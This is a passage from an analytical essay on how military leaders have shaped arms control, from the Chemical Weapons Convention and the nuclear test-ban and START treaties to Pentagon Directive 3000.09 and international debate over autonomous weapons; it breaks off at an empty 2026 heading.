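Usefulness explains this compromise well. The Pentagon defended tear gas and herbicides, which American troops had been using. It put up little resistance to giving up first use of nerve gas or mustard gas, which the United States had already renounced. As with blinding lasers, the exceptions closely matched what forces wanted to keep. But the armed forces did not keep every practice from Vietnam, where they had used herbicides to strip whole forests as well as the edges of bases. By the time of the compromise, the war was deeply unpopular and American troops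 had left, so the Pentagon was defending practices it no longer needed every day.

### The convention of 1993

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in January 1993, goes much further than the protocol. It bans making and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and it requires states to destroy their stocks and accept inspections. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, so an enemy's gas attack no longer releases the victim from the rule.

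Iraq had helped to make the case for the Chemical Weapons Convention by gassing Iranian troops in the 1980s. It did not admit this until the last year of the war, when it claimed self-defence and said it supported the general ban. At a conference in Paris in 1989, 149 states condemned the use of chemical weapons. The United States had resumed production under President Reagan, but the first President Bush ended the offensive programme in anticipation of the treaty.

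When the convention reached the Senate, the serving Joint Chiefs supported it. General John Shalikashvili, their chairman, argued that the 1991 war against Iraq had shown that American forces could deter a chemical attack with good protective equipment and overwhelming conventional strength, without chemical weapons of their own. Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led those forces, said he would rather not see the United States side with Libya and North Korea, which had stayed outside the convention.

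The most prominent opponents of ratification in 1997 were civilians. Four former defence secretaries, James Schlesinger, Caspar Weinberger, Donald Rumsfeld and Dick Cheney, argued that inspectors could not catch determined cheats and that the most dangerous governments would not join. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it took effect. It attached 28 conditions, one of which protected Ford's exceptions for tear gas.

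The chiefs supported a ban on weapons they had little use for. Congress had ordered the destruction of the old stockpile in 1985, so the treaty mainly required other countries to do what the United States was already doing. An officer who expects to face gas but never to use it has good reason to want it banned. American forces had little use for gas by then partly because conventional weapons had improved, and partly because allied publics did not want the shells on their territory. A weapon an army cannot store near the front loses much of its value. The norm against gas had thus helped make it less useful, which made it easier for the chiefs to accept a stronger norm.

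Some specialists still disagreed long afterwards. Mauroni, who spent seven years as an Army chemical officer, wrote in 2014 that chemical and biological weapons had at least provided a buffer between conventional and nuclear war, and called it naive to think that abolishing unconventional weapons would make the world safer. By contrast, after the gas attacks in Syria, the American Legion's magazine (2013) published an article arguing that somebody must uphold the norm when a government breaks it. One article is not the Legion's official position, but its argument is very different from what the Legion's legislative committee was saying in the 1920s.

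### The Soviet and Russian record

The Soviet Union ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928 and built up an enormous arsenal of chemical weapons, which the protocol allowed. The Soviet government first publicly admitted to having these weapons in 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev announced that production had stopped. That year the military showed foreign visitors some of its munitions at Shikhany, a testing ground on the Volga. While diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state institute was secretly developing a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked there, described the programme in a Moscow newspaper in 1992, and the authorities arrested him.

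President Yeltsin put General Anatoly Kuntsevich in charge of the committee overseeing chemical disarmament. Kuntsevich had been deputy commander of the Soviet chemical troops and had helped to develop the weapons. Yeltsin dismissed him in 1994, and Russian investigators later accused him of helping to send ingredients for nerve gas to Syria. Choosing a man who knew the weapons program made some sense, but it also gave the chemical troops influence over their own disarmament.

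Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody used a Novichok agent to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Britain later charged officers of Russian military intelligence. In May 2024 the US government accused Russian forces in Ukraine of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, probably to drive soldiers out of fortified positions. Britain imposed sanctions on Russia's chemical defence troops that October. Russia denies both the poisoning and the allegations about Ukraine.

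If the accusations are correct, Russia gave up the bulk stocks it had prepared for a war with NATO but kept using chemicals where they still offered an advantage, as the sceptics would expect. The evidence points to military intelligence and the chemical troops, and reveals little about what the General Staff or the ordinary infantry thought of the ban. The tactical attraction has changed little, since driving men from a dugout in Ukraine is much the same problem as the one Marshall faced in the Pacific. But what a government can say about using gas has changed. In the 1920s a senator could openly defend it as the kinder way to fight, whereas Iraq and Russia have both denied using it, and when Iraq eventually admitted doing so, it still endorsed the rule it had broken.

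## Does military endorsement strengthen a treaty or hollow it out? The record on nuclear testing and arms limits

The Joint Chiefs of Staff could support the Chemical Weapons Convention without giving up much, since American forces were already destroying their chemical weapons. Limits on nuclear weapons threatened capabilities they valued far more, yet they publicly endorsed the nuclear treaties that came to a vote in the Senate in 1963, 1999 and 2010. Their endorsement can win votes, but they usually want programmes or exemptions in return. If these replace most of what the treaty takes away, the treaty restrains much less than a reader would expect from its title.

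### The chiefs' objection in 1960

Early in 1960 the State Department drafted a policy for disarmament talks among ten nations. In *Memorandum From Twining to Gates*, General Twining (1960) complained to the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, on behalf of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the diplomats judged a proposal mainly by its "negotiability", its political appeal and its effect on world opinion. He wanted them to ask first what it would do for American security. He thought the department was ready, for example, to offer troop cuts, a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons, and a halt to long-range missile tests without working out the military consequences.

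The complaint was fair, because governments can easily agree on a measure that does nothing. But the chiefs' own principles left little to negotiate. They wanted to leave nuclear weapons out of any agreement until its final stage, and to keep the American nuclear advantage until the communist states could no longer wage war successfully. They also opposed any proposal that might stigmatize a weapon the United States needed, which would have ruled out a norm like the one against gas weapons.

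One of their principles, more flexible than the others, was that the United States should accept a measure if doing so was less risky than going without it. Three years later, this principle allowed them to support a treaty they did not much like.

### The test ban and the four criteria

The chiefs had recent experience of a test ban without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, and the next month it exploded a 58-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The chiefs saw no military use for a bomb that size and dismissed it as a stunt. They had more reason to worry about American readiness. *Council of War* (Rearden, 2012), an official history of the Joint Chiefs, quotes a manager of the American tests as saying that expertise had "gone to pot" during the pause. Delays and failed experiments continued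 into 1962.

President Kennedy wanted to ban all tests, but he thought neither Washington nor Moscow would accept that. He settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which left both sides free to test underground. The Joint Chiefs had no representative on the 13-member delegation he sent to Moscow in July 1963. By Rearden's account, Kennedy had lost faith in them after the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. When he called them in on 24 July to ask for their cooperation, they were considering a draft memorandum that advised rejecting the treaty unless "overriding nonmilitary considerations" dictated otherwise. Under pressure from Kennedy and their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, they shelved it.

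The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* followed a week later. The chiefs said they had put aside their earlier positions and measured this treaty against four criteria. They did not give a verdict on each criterion, but their reasoning implies the verdicts in the last column below.

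| Criterion | What the chiefs found | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union must have no important advantage that the United States could not overcome under the treaty | The Soviets led in very powerful weapons, and the United States could not catch up. The Soviets could eventually match the American lead in small weapons by testing underground | No |
| Successful cheating must not seriously affect the military balance | Secret tests in the air or under water ran a fairly high risk of detection, and tests in space would be costly and difficult. Any Soviet gains would be relatively minor | Yes, with safeguards |
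| The United States must be able to leave without undue delay | Ninety days' notice was satisfactory, although the Soviets might leave abruptly and begin a long series of tests | Yes |
| If the treaty falls short on advantage or cheating, it must bring compensating gains elsewhere | It might divide the Soviet Union from China, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce tension | Yes, if the gains appeared |

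Apart from the word "nuclear", the criteria could apply to almost any technology, including AI.

The chiefs gave reasons why the treaty's failure on the first criterion mattered less. They had never thought it important to have the very largest bombs, and they judged the United States clearly ahead in its overall ability to wage strategic nuclear war. Matching the American lead in small weapons would also strain the Soviet economy. Under the treaty, neither country could learn as much about the effects of nuclear explosions, or build as good a missile defence, as it could with atmospheric tests.

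The chiefs endorsed the treaty because, they wrote, a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing and a treaty that most of the world signed would together offset the technical disadvantages. In 1960 Twining had criticised diplomats for caring too much about politics. The chiefs had not quite reversed themselves, because a quarrel between two enemies improves security in a way that approval at the United Nations does not. But officers are no better than diplomats at predicting such a quarrel, and the chiefs had consulted the State Department and the CIA for their review, so the judgement that tipped the balance was not really a military one. The prediction was half right. China denounced the treaty and its break with Moscow deepened, but it tested its first bomb in October 1964.

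### The four safeguards and General Power

The chiefs said they could accept the remaining risks if the government adopted four safeguards. They wanted a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests, modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, and the means to resume atmospheric tests promptly. They also wanted better ways to detect violations and to follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

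Better detection would help catch cheating. The other safeguards mostly protected what American weapon designers were already doing, so they look like the demands of an institution defending itself. After 1961, though, the chiefs had good reason to want laboratories and test sites that could restart quickly, and a Soviet leader who knew they could would have had less to gain by breaking the treaty. The chiefs said their most serious worry was a "euphoria in the West" that would make allied countries unwilling to keep spending on defence. A sincere fear of this and an interest in larger budgets would both lead the chiefs to advise continued spending.

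General Thomas Power, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, would not support the treaty even with safeguards. According to Time, he testified at a closed Senate hearing without any senior Pentagon civilian knowing beforehand. He told the senators that the treaty was "not in the best interests of the U.S." because he doubted that the country could or would keep its nuclear superiority under it. Feaver's agency theory allows officers to dissent openly, but surprising his superiors, as Power did, is harder to defend.

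Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief and Power's predecessor at the command, had approved the joint statement. But when asked, he said he thought he would have opposed the treaty if American negotiators had not already initialled it. General Earle Wheeler of the Army thought he would probably have supported it anyway, and General David Shoup of the Marines said he had favoured it before it was initialled. These answers fit Legro's view that services differ. LeMay complained that the United States had no bomb of 50 to 100 megatons, a weapon that mattered much more to an air force built around strategic bombing than to the Marines.

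Scientists disagreed as well. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, called the signing a mistake, and Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, contradicted him. Senator Thomas Kuchel asked the chemist Willard Libby how a senator should decide when eminent scientists and generals were on both sides. Libby told him to make up his own mind. With the experts divided, a joint statement from all the chiefs probably carried more weight than it would have otherwise.

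### Two readings of the bargain

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September 1963. It would have fallen short of the required two-thirds if fifteen of the eighty had voted the other way, and Rearden thinks it almost certainly would have failed if the chiefs had opposed it. On this reading, the safeguards were a reasonable concession. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped spreading radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests, and the treaty helped prepare the way for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) later in the decade.

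The less favourable reading starts from the fact that two-thirds of American nuclear tests came after the treaty. On the usual count, which leaves out joint tests with Britain, the United States carried out 300 tests by the end of 1962, 47 in 1963, and 683 from 1964 until it stopped in 1992. From 1964 to 1970 it averaged about 45 a year, about half the record of 96 set in 1962 but nearly twice the yearly average for 1951 to 1958.

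These figures are good evidence that the treaty did little to slow weapons development. They are weaker evidence that the safeguards were to blame, because the treaty itself permitted underground tests and the laboratories would have wanted them anyway. The safeguards added a promise to fund a large testing programme, which later governments would have found awkward to break. Campaigners also lost their best argument for going further, because moving the tests underground removed the fallout that had frightened the public, but this would have happened whatever the chiefs had asked for.

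In 1963, Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections a complete test ban would need, so the safeguards did not displace one. If the safeguards delayed a complete ban, they did so in the 1970s, when governments considered one again.

### The case against a complete ban

In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the parties said they would seek an end to all tests. When President Nixon's staff reviewed that commitment in 1972, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent the defence secretary a long argument against it. He wrote that the commitment dated from a time of American superiority, which had since ended, and that underground testing had since given the forces weapons they could rely on. If testing stopped, he argued, the best scientists would leave for more stimulating work, the laboratories would atrophy and the test sites would lose their capability.

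Moorer's memorandum is the best evidence that the safeguards made a complete ban harder to achieve. In 1963 the chiefs had asked for strong laboratories and continued tests as conditions for accepting a partial ban. Nine years later, one of their main arguments against a complete ban was the prospect of losing these safeguards. The chiefs' opinion predated the safeguards, since they had pressed Kennedy to resume testing almost from the day he took office. But the safeguards gave them a working programme to defend, with employees and a record of success.

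Moorer also made arguments that did not depend on the safeguards. He said that instruments could not reliably tell a small nuclear explosion from an earthquake below a magnitude of about 4 to 4.5, and that many of the detection stations were in foreign countries that could expel them. He added that the Soviet Union was planning a civil engineering project with 250 nuclear explosions, any of which might conceal a weapons test. He also used one arms limit as a reason to oppose another, arguing that if SALT fixed the number of weapons, their quality would matter more, and improving it would require tests.

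At the White House, Odeen advised Kissinger in *JCS Opposition to Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that the memorandum was a "highly charged, emotional document" that mixed real problems with unsupported assertions. Kissinger noted that it was "a brief not an analysis". Officers who overstate a good case can lose the consideration it deserves, at least from civilians whose staff can check their claims.

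In 1977 President Carter opened talks with Britain and the Soviet Union on a complete nuclear test ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (1977) documents the chiefs' resistance over the next year. That November they argued that the treaty should allow some very small nuclear explosions, to check the stockpile and keep designers in practice, and they asked what safeguards a ban would require and what they would cost. In June 1978 their staff objected to draft instructions for the American negotiators three times in four days, each time because Washington had not settled its overall approach. On 16 June the staff rejected another draft, saying that its proposed network of seismic stations in the Soviet Union would make a total ban "essentially unverifiable". Five days later they dropped the objection and recorded that the government had overruled them.

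Huntington's ideal officer would have acted much as the chiefs did, arguing hard and then complying. But their repeated requests for another review also resemble the foot-dragging that Feaver expects from officers who dislike a policy. It is hard to be sure which this was, because the chiefs had grounds for asking. A Pentagon paper that January had called 20 stations "probably a safe negotiating number" but stated that no authoritative technical analysis supported it.

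In September 1978 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the secretary of state that they could find no causal link between a test ban and other countries' decisions about building nuclear weapons. They added that a ban lasting only three to five years, after which the United States might test again, would do little to stop proliferation. Carter's officials had shortened the proposed ban partly to satisfy critics in the laboratories and the Pentagon, who doubted that warheads would stay reliable for longer without tests. The shorter term gave those critics a new argument against the ban. The talks ended in 1980 without a treaty. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Carter's election defeat that year did at least as much to end them as the chiefs had.

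### Endorsement without ratification

By the mid-1990s the Cold War was over, the United States had stopped testing, and the chiefs were willing to support a complete ban. In August 1995 President Clinton decided to seek a treaty that would forbid even the smallest nuclear explosion, and he announced a new set of safeguards. Like the chiefs' list of 1963, they covered laboratories, readiness to test again, and better monitoring. The main change was that underground tests were replaced by a programme of computer simulation and laboratory experiments, which officials called stockpile stewardship. The president could also withdraw from the treaty if the supreme national interest required a test.

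Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996. FAS's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff call for prompt CTBT ratification* reproduces a White House summary of the military's support. In February 1999 General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that the chiefs wanted the Senate to approve the treaty together with the safeguards. Four former chairmen, John Shalikashvili, Colin Powell, William Crowe and David Jones, had also endorsed it. The stewardship programme seemed to be working, since the defence and energy secretaries had just certified for the third year running that the stockpile was safe and did not need testing.

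The Senate rejected the treaty that October by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed 67 votes in favour. *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Spring, 2001), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives the opponents' case. Six former defence secretaries had opposed the treaty. Opponents doubted that anyone could vouch for warheads without nuclear tests. By 1987, Spring writes, a third of the weapons in the stockpile had needed tests after they entered service, and in three-quarters of those cases a nuclear explosion had revealed the fault. The number of warhead types had fallen from 30 in 1985 to nine, so a single fault might put a large share of the arsenal out of use. Spring saw little value in the right to withdraw, because the United States has rarely left an arms control treaty.

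Military endorsement seems to have been necessary in 1963, but it was not enough in 1999. Party politics explains some of the difference, since only four Republican senators voted for the later treaty, whereas the earlier one had support in both parties. The safeguards were also less reassuring in 1999. In 1963 the main safeguard was continued testing, which the laboratories already knew how to do. In 1999 the Senate had to trust a scientific programme that some of the laboratories' own designers doubted. One of them called maintaining warheads without tests "a religious exercise, not science". Generals can speak with authority about which weapons their forces need, but whether an ageing warhead will still explode is a question for physicists, who disagreed about the answer.

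Clinton asked Shalikashvili, who had retired, to study the senators' objections. In January 2001 he reported that the technical problems were manageable as long as future governments paid for the programme and held it to high standards. He proposed that the Senate and the administration jointly review the treaty every ten years after it took effect. Spring answered that joining the treaty would corrupt military advice, because officials would feel pressure to overlook faults in the stockpile and officers would avoid asking for new weapons that needed tests. Disarmament campaigners usually have the opposite concern, that military advice corrupts treaties. The new Bush administration did not ask the Senate to vote again.

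The 1995 safeguards do not seem to have hollowed out the CTBT, since they allowed no nuclear explosions. They did preserve the arsenal, which disappointed people who hoped that a test ban would let it decay. They may also have helped the United States keep up its moratorium after the treaty failed, because each annual certification removed a reason to test.

### Counting warheads

In the meantime the two countries had begun to reduce their long-range nuclear forces. They signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in 1991 and START II in 1993, though START II never took effect. At Helsinki in 1997, Clinton and President Boris Yeltsin agreed to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 deployed strategic warheads each in a third treaty. The chiefs approved that range after a thorough study.

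Russia could not afford to maintain the 2,000 to 2,500 warheads in the Helsinki range and began asking for 1,500. Clinton had reason to consider it because he wanted Russia to amend the 1972 treaty against missile defences so that the United States could build a limited system. The Arms Control Association's *Joint Chiefs of Staff 'Uncomfortable' With Start III Reductions Below 2,000-2,500* reports that a Republican committee chairman called the chiefs to testify on 23 May 2000, less than two weeks before a summit in Moscow. Admiral Jay Johnson, the head of the Navy, said he was "quite uncomfortable" about going below the range without the necessary analysis, and Shelton said the chiefs unanimously supported the range. Their testimony appeared to take away one of the few things Clinton could have offered the Russians.

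This was obstruction of a sort, but the chiefs pointed out only that nobody had asked them to study lower numbers, although Russia had been proposing them for years. They had not said that such numbers were dangerous. The administration could have ordered the study but may have preferred not to, since a formal answer from the chiefs might have been worse than none. The floor did not last. President George W. Bush agreed to a range of 1,700 to 2,200 in 2002, and the chiefs later supported New START, the 2010 treaty that set a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The figures are not strictly comparable, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

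Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to the Senate in 2010 that New START had the full support of the uniformed military. The Washington Times reports that he was answering a request from Senator John Kerry that he had received the same day. Mullen argued that the treaty left the United States with a strong and flexible nuclear force, and that without it there would be no American inspectors at Russian sites. Defence officials added that the country would then have to take surveillance equipment from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to watch Russian missiles. The chiefs therefore valued the treaty partly because it provided intelligence without diverting that equipment.

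In his letter, Mullen also explained what the military had protected during the talks. Russia wanted to ban conventional warheads on long-range missiles. The chiefs rejected a ban but agreed to count such warheads under the treaty's limits. The Pentagon mainly intended to build a newer kind of conventional weapon, which glides along the upper atmosphere, and American negotiators made clear that they would not count it. Mullen was confident that the treaty would not constrain missile defence.

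As with blinding lasers and tear gas, the rule did not cover what the forces planned to do. New START still limited nuclear weapons and provided for inspections, so the exemptions did not make it meaningless. The chiefs also asked for less than they had in 1963. Senators did most of the public bargaining this time, and President Obama promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex before the Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26.

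### The General Staff in Moscow

American military chiefs have bargaining power because a president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Soviet leaders needed no such vote, and their General Staff got its influence by controlling the information others received. Lambeth (1990), in *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?*, found that before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the defence ministry and the General Staff had almost exclusive control of military doctrine and, to a considerable degree, of positions in arms talks.

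Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the SALT talks, told a conference that his foreign ministry did not know its own country's nuclear doctrine and that its diplomats got most of their knowledge of nuclear war from American sources (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*). He said Soviet negotiators never volunteered a figure for their own weapons, but waited for the Americans to give one and then accepted or adjusted it. Dobrynin also recalled, in a passage from a transcript held by the National Security Archive, that he called a Soviet bomber by its NATO name, Backfire, in his telegrams home because its Russian name was secret.

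Dobrynin admitted that he was exaggerating a little. He said that soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers worked well together once they were in Geneva, and that a committee of senior officials in Moscow helped to coordinate them. His main point is still believable, because if a general said that one missile was worth five of another type, a Soviet diplomat had no information with which to argue. An American president could at least appoint a civilian expert, such as Harold Brown, who was able to question such claims.

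Secrecy also affected the terms of agreements. Dobrynin said the diplomats had no theory of what made the nuclear balance stable, so they insisted on equal numbers and repeated the same answers. During the first SALT talks the Soviet delegation refused to define a "heavy" missile precisely, and the Soviet Union later deployed a new missile much larger than the one it replaced. The American chiefs usually got what they wanted through side programmes that Congress debated and funded. In Moscow, military preferences were more likely to go straight into the negotiating position, and outsiders could only guess what they were.

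Under Gorbachev, the foreign ministry and civilian researchers began to challenge the officers. Lambeth reports that the high command regarded the newcomers as dilettantes and in 1990 still kept them out of detailed planning. But officers could also speed up a negotiation. At a Washington summit in the late 1980s, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev headed the Soviet side of the arms control working group opposite the veteran American negotiator Paul Nitze. They planned to work through the day, resume after an embassy dinner and report to their leaders in the morning. A marshal who knew the weapons and had authority to make concessions could settle matters that a diplomat would have had to refer to Moscow.

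Russia's foreign ministry leads its delegations, but CNA (2024), an American research organization, finds that the military's influence varies with how far it can monopolize information and keep civilians out. The most important office is the General Staff's Main Operational Directorate, which plans for nuclear war, and CNA suggests that its presence at talks signals that Russia is serious. According to CNA, Russian military writers value arms control because it makes the future size of their forces predictable and limits arms races. The U.S. Joint Chiefs made a similar case for New START, which suggests that the two militaries could sometimes want the same treaty.

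The Russian and American militaries have wanted different terms. PIR Center (2021), a Russian research institute, used leaked American cables to reconstruct the New START talks, in which the two sides argued over verification and over telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. Russia obtained a limit that covered empty launchers as well as those ready to fire. *Russia Skeptical of Any Deeper Nuclear Cuts* (The Moscow Times, 2013) reports that General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, said in May 2013 that deeper nuclear cuts would require matching limits on precise conventional weapons. The American chiefs had kept much the same weapons out of New START three years before. Each military had a reasonable case, but together their conditions left very little room for another treaty.

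### After New START

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) points out that, for the first time in decades, no agreement limits American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. President Putin had offered to observe the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein mention reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

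The limits may have outlived the treaty for a time. NIPP (2026), an American think tank that is highly critical of Russia's record on arms control, wrote in June that the United States had kept to the limits until February and still appeared to be doing so. The United States has no obligation to continue, and the inspections that made the treaty valuable to Mullen have ended. According to a Russian state media report, *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said in July that Washington had confirmed it was ready to return stored warheads to service quickly and to refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons.

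Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it and announced no arms control talks. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to accept a limit because it has somewhat more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. These are the positions of political leaders and do not show what any of the three militaries advised.

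A long gap would also change the militaries. CNA warned in 2024 that without active agreements, Russia could end up with a generation of officers who had never negotiated or carried out an arms treaty. The American services could lose the same experience.

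## Do military rules on autonomous weapons build an international norm or replace one?

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, a year before the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss such weapons. The order was reversed for nuclear testing, where President Kennedy negotiated a treaty and then asked the generals to endorse it. Some people see policies like the directive as early drafts of international law, while others think governments offer them to avoid having such law.

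### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023) keeps the earlier version's main distinction, which is based on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. If an officer sees a column of tanks and fires a homing missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous even though it steers itself, because the officer chose that column. If the officer sends out a drone to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group.

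With either kind of weapon, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Klare (2023) points out in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that neither version defines "appropriate". Other provisions give the phrase some content. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Operators must have displays that are easy to understand and clear procedures for switching functions off, but nobody has to approve each target.

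Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, two civilians (the under secretary for policy and the under secretary for research and engineering) and one officer (the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) must all approve it. Before troops receive the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions or targets can require a new review.

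The exemptions from senior approval cover semi-autonomous weapons and non-lethal measures against equipment, such as jamming. They also cover weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against missiles and other equipment, if a person supervises and can stop the weapons. The 2023 revision added supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending". By his reading, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval if the cannon fired only at equipment, although enemy tanks usually have people in them.

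The revision also exempted networked defences that are supervised remotely. Breaking Defense inferred that such a weapon could keep firing after losing contact with its supervisor. That is debatable, because the directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let an operator intervene, and an operator with no connection cannot. The directive does not settle what should happen when contact is lost.

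The deputy secretary of defence, a civilian, can waive the review in cases of urgent military need if one of the senior reviewers asks. The vice chairman is one of those reviewers, so he can either block a weapon or ask for its review to be waived.

### Ten years without a known review

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo" the senior review. In 2022 Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. On 30 January 2023, five days after the revised directive took effect, Pentagon officials told campaigners that they could not comment on specific weapons.

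Breaking Defense noted that the 2019 statement left open whether officials had waived the review for some weapons. Horowitz's answer makes this less likely, since a service would be unlikely to ask to waive a review it had not triggered. A simpler explanation is that the most autonomous American weapons were still experiments. The directive applies from formal development onward, and Horowitz said in 2023 that it did not cover earlier scientific work. Another reason, according to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, is that the 2012 version did not explain whom to approach for a review or how to begin one.

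The lack of cases could mean that the services avoided designs that would need review, or that the rule never constrained anyone. Records of weapons that engineers changed or abandoned because of the directive would help show which is true, but officials have not published any. The services also have the kind of information advantage Feaver describes, because senior reviewers see a weapon only if its service submits it.

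The revision made it easier to seek approval. It added a flow chart, the ethical principles the Pentagon had adopted in 2020, and a permanent working group with four seats for the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Klare reads this as a road map for getting weapons approved. He counted six uses of "sufficient confidence" in the new version and none in the old. Clearer procedures would also help reviewers catch a dangerous design, so his evidence does not prove that the rules became weaker. But Horowitz said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

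### Judgement or control

CCW members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in November 2017. By then many delegates were using the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 had put forward in 2013. American delegates preferred the directive's wording. In a paper for the experts in August 2018, they argued that the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement over force without controlling the weapon by hand.

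The ICRC's *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) called for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack, whether the necessary human control is described as "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate". On this view, the choice of adjective matters less than the dispute over it suggests. Whether to require human control or human judgement is a harder question.

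A commander might release a drone to attack radar vehicles anywhere in a valley over the next six hours, having judged that the radars are lawful targets and that few civilians live there. That may be enough to meet the American standard. The ICRC would also ask whether she could predict roughly when and where the drone would strike, and whether someone could call it off. The two standards may be closer in practice, because the American directive also sets limits of time and area and calls for ways to deactivate a weapon. But a treaty that required control would let other governments judge whether the United States had enough control, while a national policy leaves that judgement to the Pentagon.

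The eleven guiding principles that the experts adopted in 2019 did not settle the wording. In 2023, CCW members told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair produced a series of drafts, which by 2025 combined "judgement" and "control" in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Defining the weapon caused less trouble. JURIST reports that UN guidance describes weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, which is very close to the Pentagon's 2012 definition.

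### The declaration and the summits

The US delegation told the CCW experts in April 2018 that it did "not support the negotiation of a political or legally binding document". It argued that existing humanitarian law was a robust framework and that national weapons reviews were critical to applying it. The United States launched its own political document less than five years later.

The State Department presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. Much of it came from the Pentagon's ethical principles, which are also in the directive. One of them requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", and the declaration has a similar clause. This clause addresses control over the AI system more directly than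 most of the debate in Geneva does. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version left that out.

By late 2024, 58 states had joined, including Britain, France, Germany, Israel, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Russia or India. Austria, Belgium and Ireland also joined and later sponsored a proposal to negotiate a treaty.

The Hague meeting was also the first of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Foreign and defence ministries jointly organized the Dutch and South Korean summits, so defence ministries did help write voluntary rules. About 60 governments endorsed the call to action in The Hague, including the United States and China. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the hosts did not invite Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments, including the United States but not China,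 endorsed a more detailed blueprint, which brought back the commitment on nuclear weapons. In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document. Britain, France and Germany were among them, but the United States and China were not.

The three documents became more demanding over time, so the falling numbers do not prove that governments cared less. But the process is voluntary and lost both of the leading military AI powers in three years, which makes it a fairly weak foundation for a treaty.

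### Who wanted what in 2026

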